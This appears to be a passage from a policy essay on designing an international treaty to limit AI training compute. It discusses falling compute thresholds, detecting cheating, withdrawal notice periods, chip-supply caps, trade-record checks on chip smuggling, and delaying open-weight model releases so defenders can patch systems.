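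A temporary limit is worth having only if people use the time well. In Gan's simulation, a 24-month mutual pause with safety research cuts the chance of catastrophe from 80% to 7% if the first country to finish can end the danger from the other. If the follower instead continues until it has built the same kind of system, the pause cuts the chance from 99% to 79%. On either assumption, two years is too short if alignment takes decades, as Scher and colleagues expect, but it may be plenty if the goal is to secure hospitals and banks and that takes only a few months.

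### Designing for a moving target

A compute limit should fall over time without waiting for a new treaty. The parties could agree in advance to cut it by two-thirds each year unless they vote otherwise. If efficiency improved sixfold a year rather than threefold, the limit would be eight times too loose after three years. A technical body should therefore also measure each year how little compute a training run needs to reach a chosen score on a fixed set of tests. This testing could reveal useful methods, so the body would have to keep some results secret.

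Even a limit that is lowered over time would eventually stop being useful. It would drop from 10²⁶ to 10²² operations in a little over eight years at a threefold annual gain, and in just over five years at a sixfold gain. Three or four chips could perform 10²² operations in 90 days. A limit that low would cover a large amount of harmless work, so governments would need rules based on what models can do and who can use them.

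Gan's response window shrinks by about a month and a half every six months, so a review every two years would be too slow, and the deadlines for detecting and answering violations have to shrink too. In his example, a country that cheats at month 12 catches up after 8.61 months. Inspectors who took ten months to detect the cheating would be too late, even if they met a deadline that was short enough when the agreement began. Deciding how to respond also takes time. If a government needs one month to restart its programme, the last date for cooperation moves from month 18.9 to month 14.8. Parties should therefore agree on their responses before anyone cheats.

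Withdrawal rules have a similar problem. Finke warns that the four-month notice period he proposes could become too long if smaller data centres, which are quicker to build, are enough to break the limit. But a shorter period would give the remaining parties less time to prepare for a departure.

Controlling the supply of chips addresses the cause of Gan's shrinking window. A cap on production, like the one in MIRI's draft treaty, would slow the growth of the compute available to a secret programme. Keeping methods secret would also help. In Gan's model, halving the rate of diffusion adds 2.9 months to the follower's initial catch-up time, while halving the growth of the follower's research capacity adds 1.3 months. But secrecy makes inspections harder. The openness that Plan A requires could make checks easier but give followers more to copy, and Gan does not work out which effect is larger.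 A sensible compromise would be to show inspectors more than the public sees, and to publish safety methods before methods that make training more efficient.

Membership should grow as more countries become able to break the rules. An agreement could begin with the United States, China and the main chip suppliers, and invite any country whose computers could together exceed the current limit. As the limit fell, more countries would qualify. This would not satisfy countries that think they deserve a voice because the risks already affect them. Scher and Thiergart point out that concentrating chips in fewer countries reduces the number of governments that must cooperate. This would make inspections easier, but it is unattractive to countries that want their own computing power.

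Each new member also adds trade records that can be checked against those of other members. In 2024 and 2025, China recorded $3.8 billion of servers imported from Malaysia, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports. Epoch AI considers the difference consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips. Malaysia's trade minister has since said that data centres there will have to disclose their chip imports and power use, according to The Vanguard USA. If every country on a trade route kept such records in the same form, inspectors could compare them within weeks instead of waiting for researchers to notice a gap.

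Rules on publishing models need more caution than rules on training, because a model cannot be recalled once it is published. Governments could require outside tests before a developer publishes a model above an agreed level of capability, and delay the release if the model would greatly help an attacker. Both the United States and China would have to apply the rule, or users would download models from the country that did not. Developers would also have to guard unpublished models against theft. Delays would hurt countries that depend on open-weight models, so they should last no longer than defenders need to prepare, and those countries should be able to use the model on monitored computers in the meantime.

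Defenders could prepare in the time it takes open-weight models to match closed ones. Suppose an open-weight model matches a closed one four months after the closed model's release, and hospitals need six months to repair the flaws it can find. The hospitals would be exposed to attackers for two months. If developers gave security teams the closed model three months before its release, the hospitals could finish a month before the open version appeared. Many countries have too few people to make the repairs that quickly without help from richer ones.
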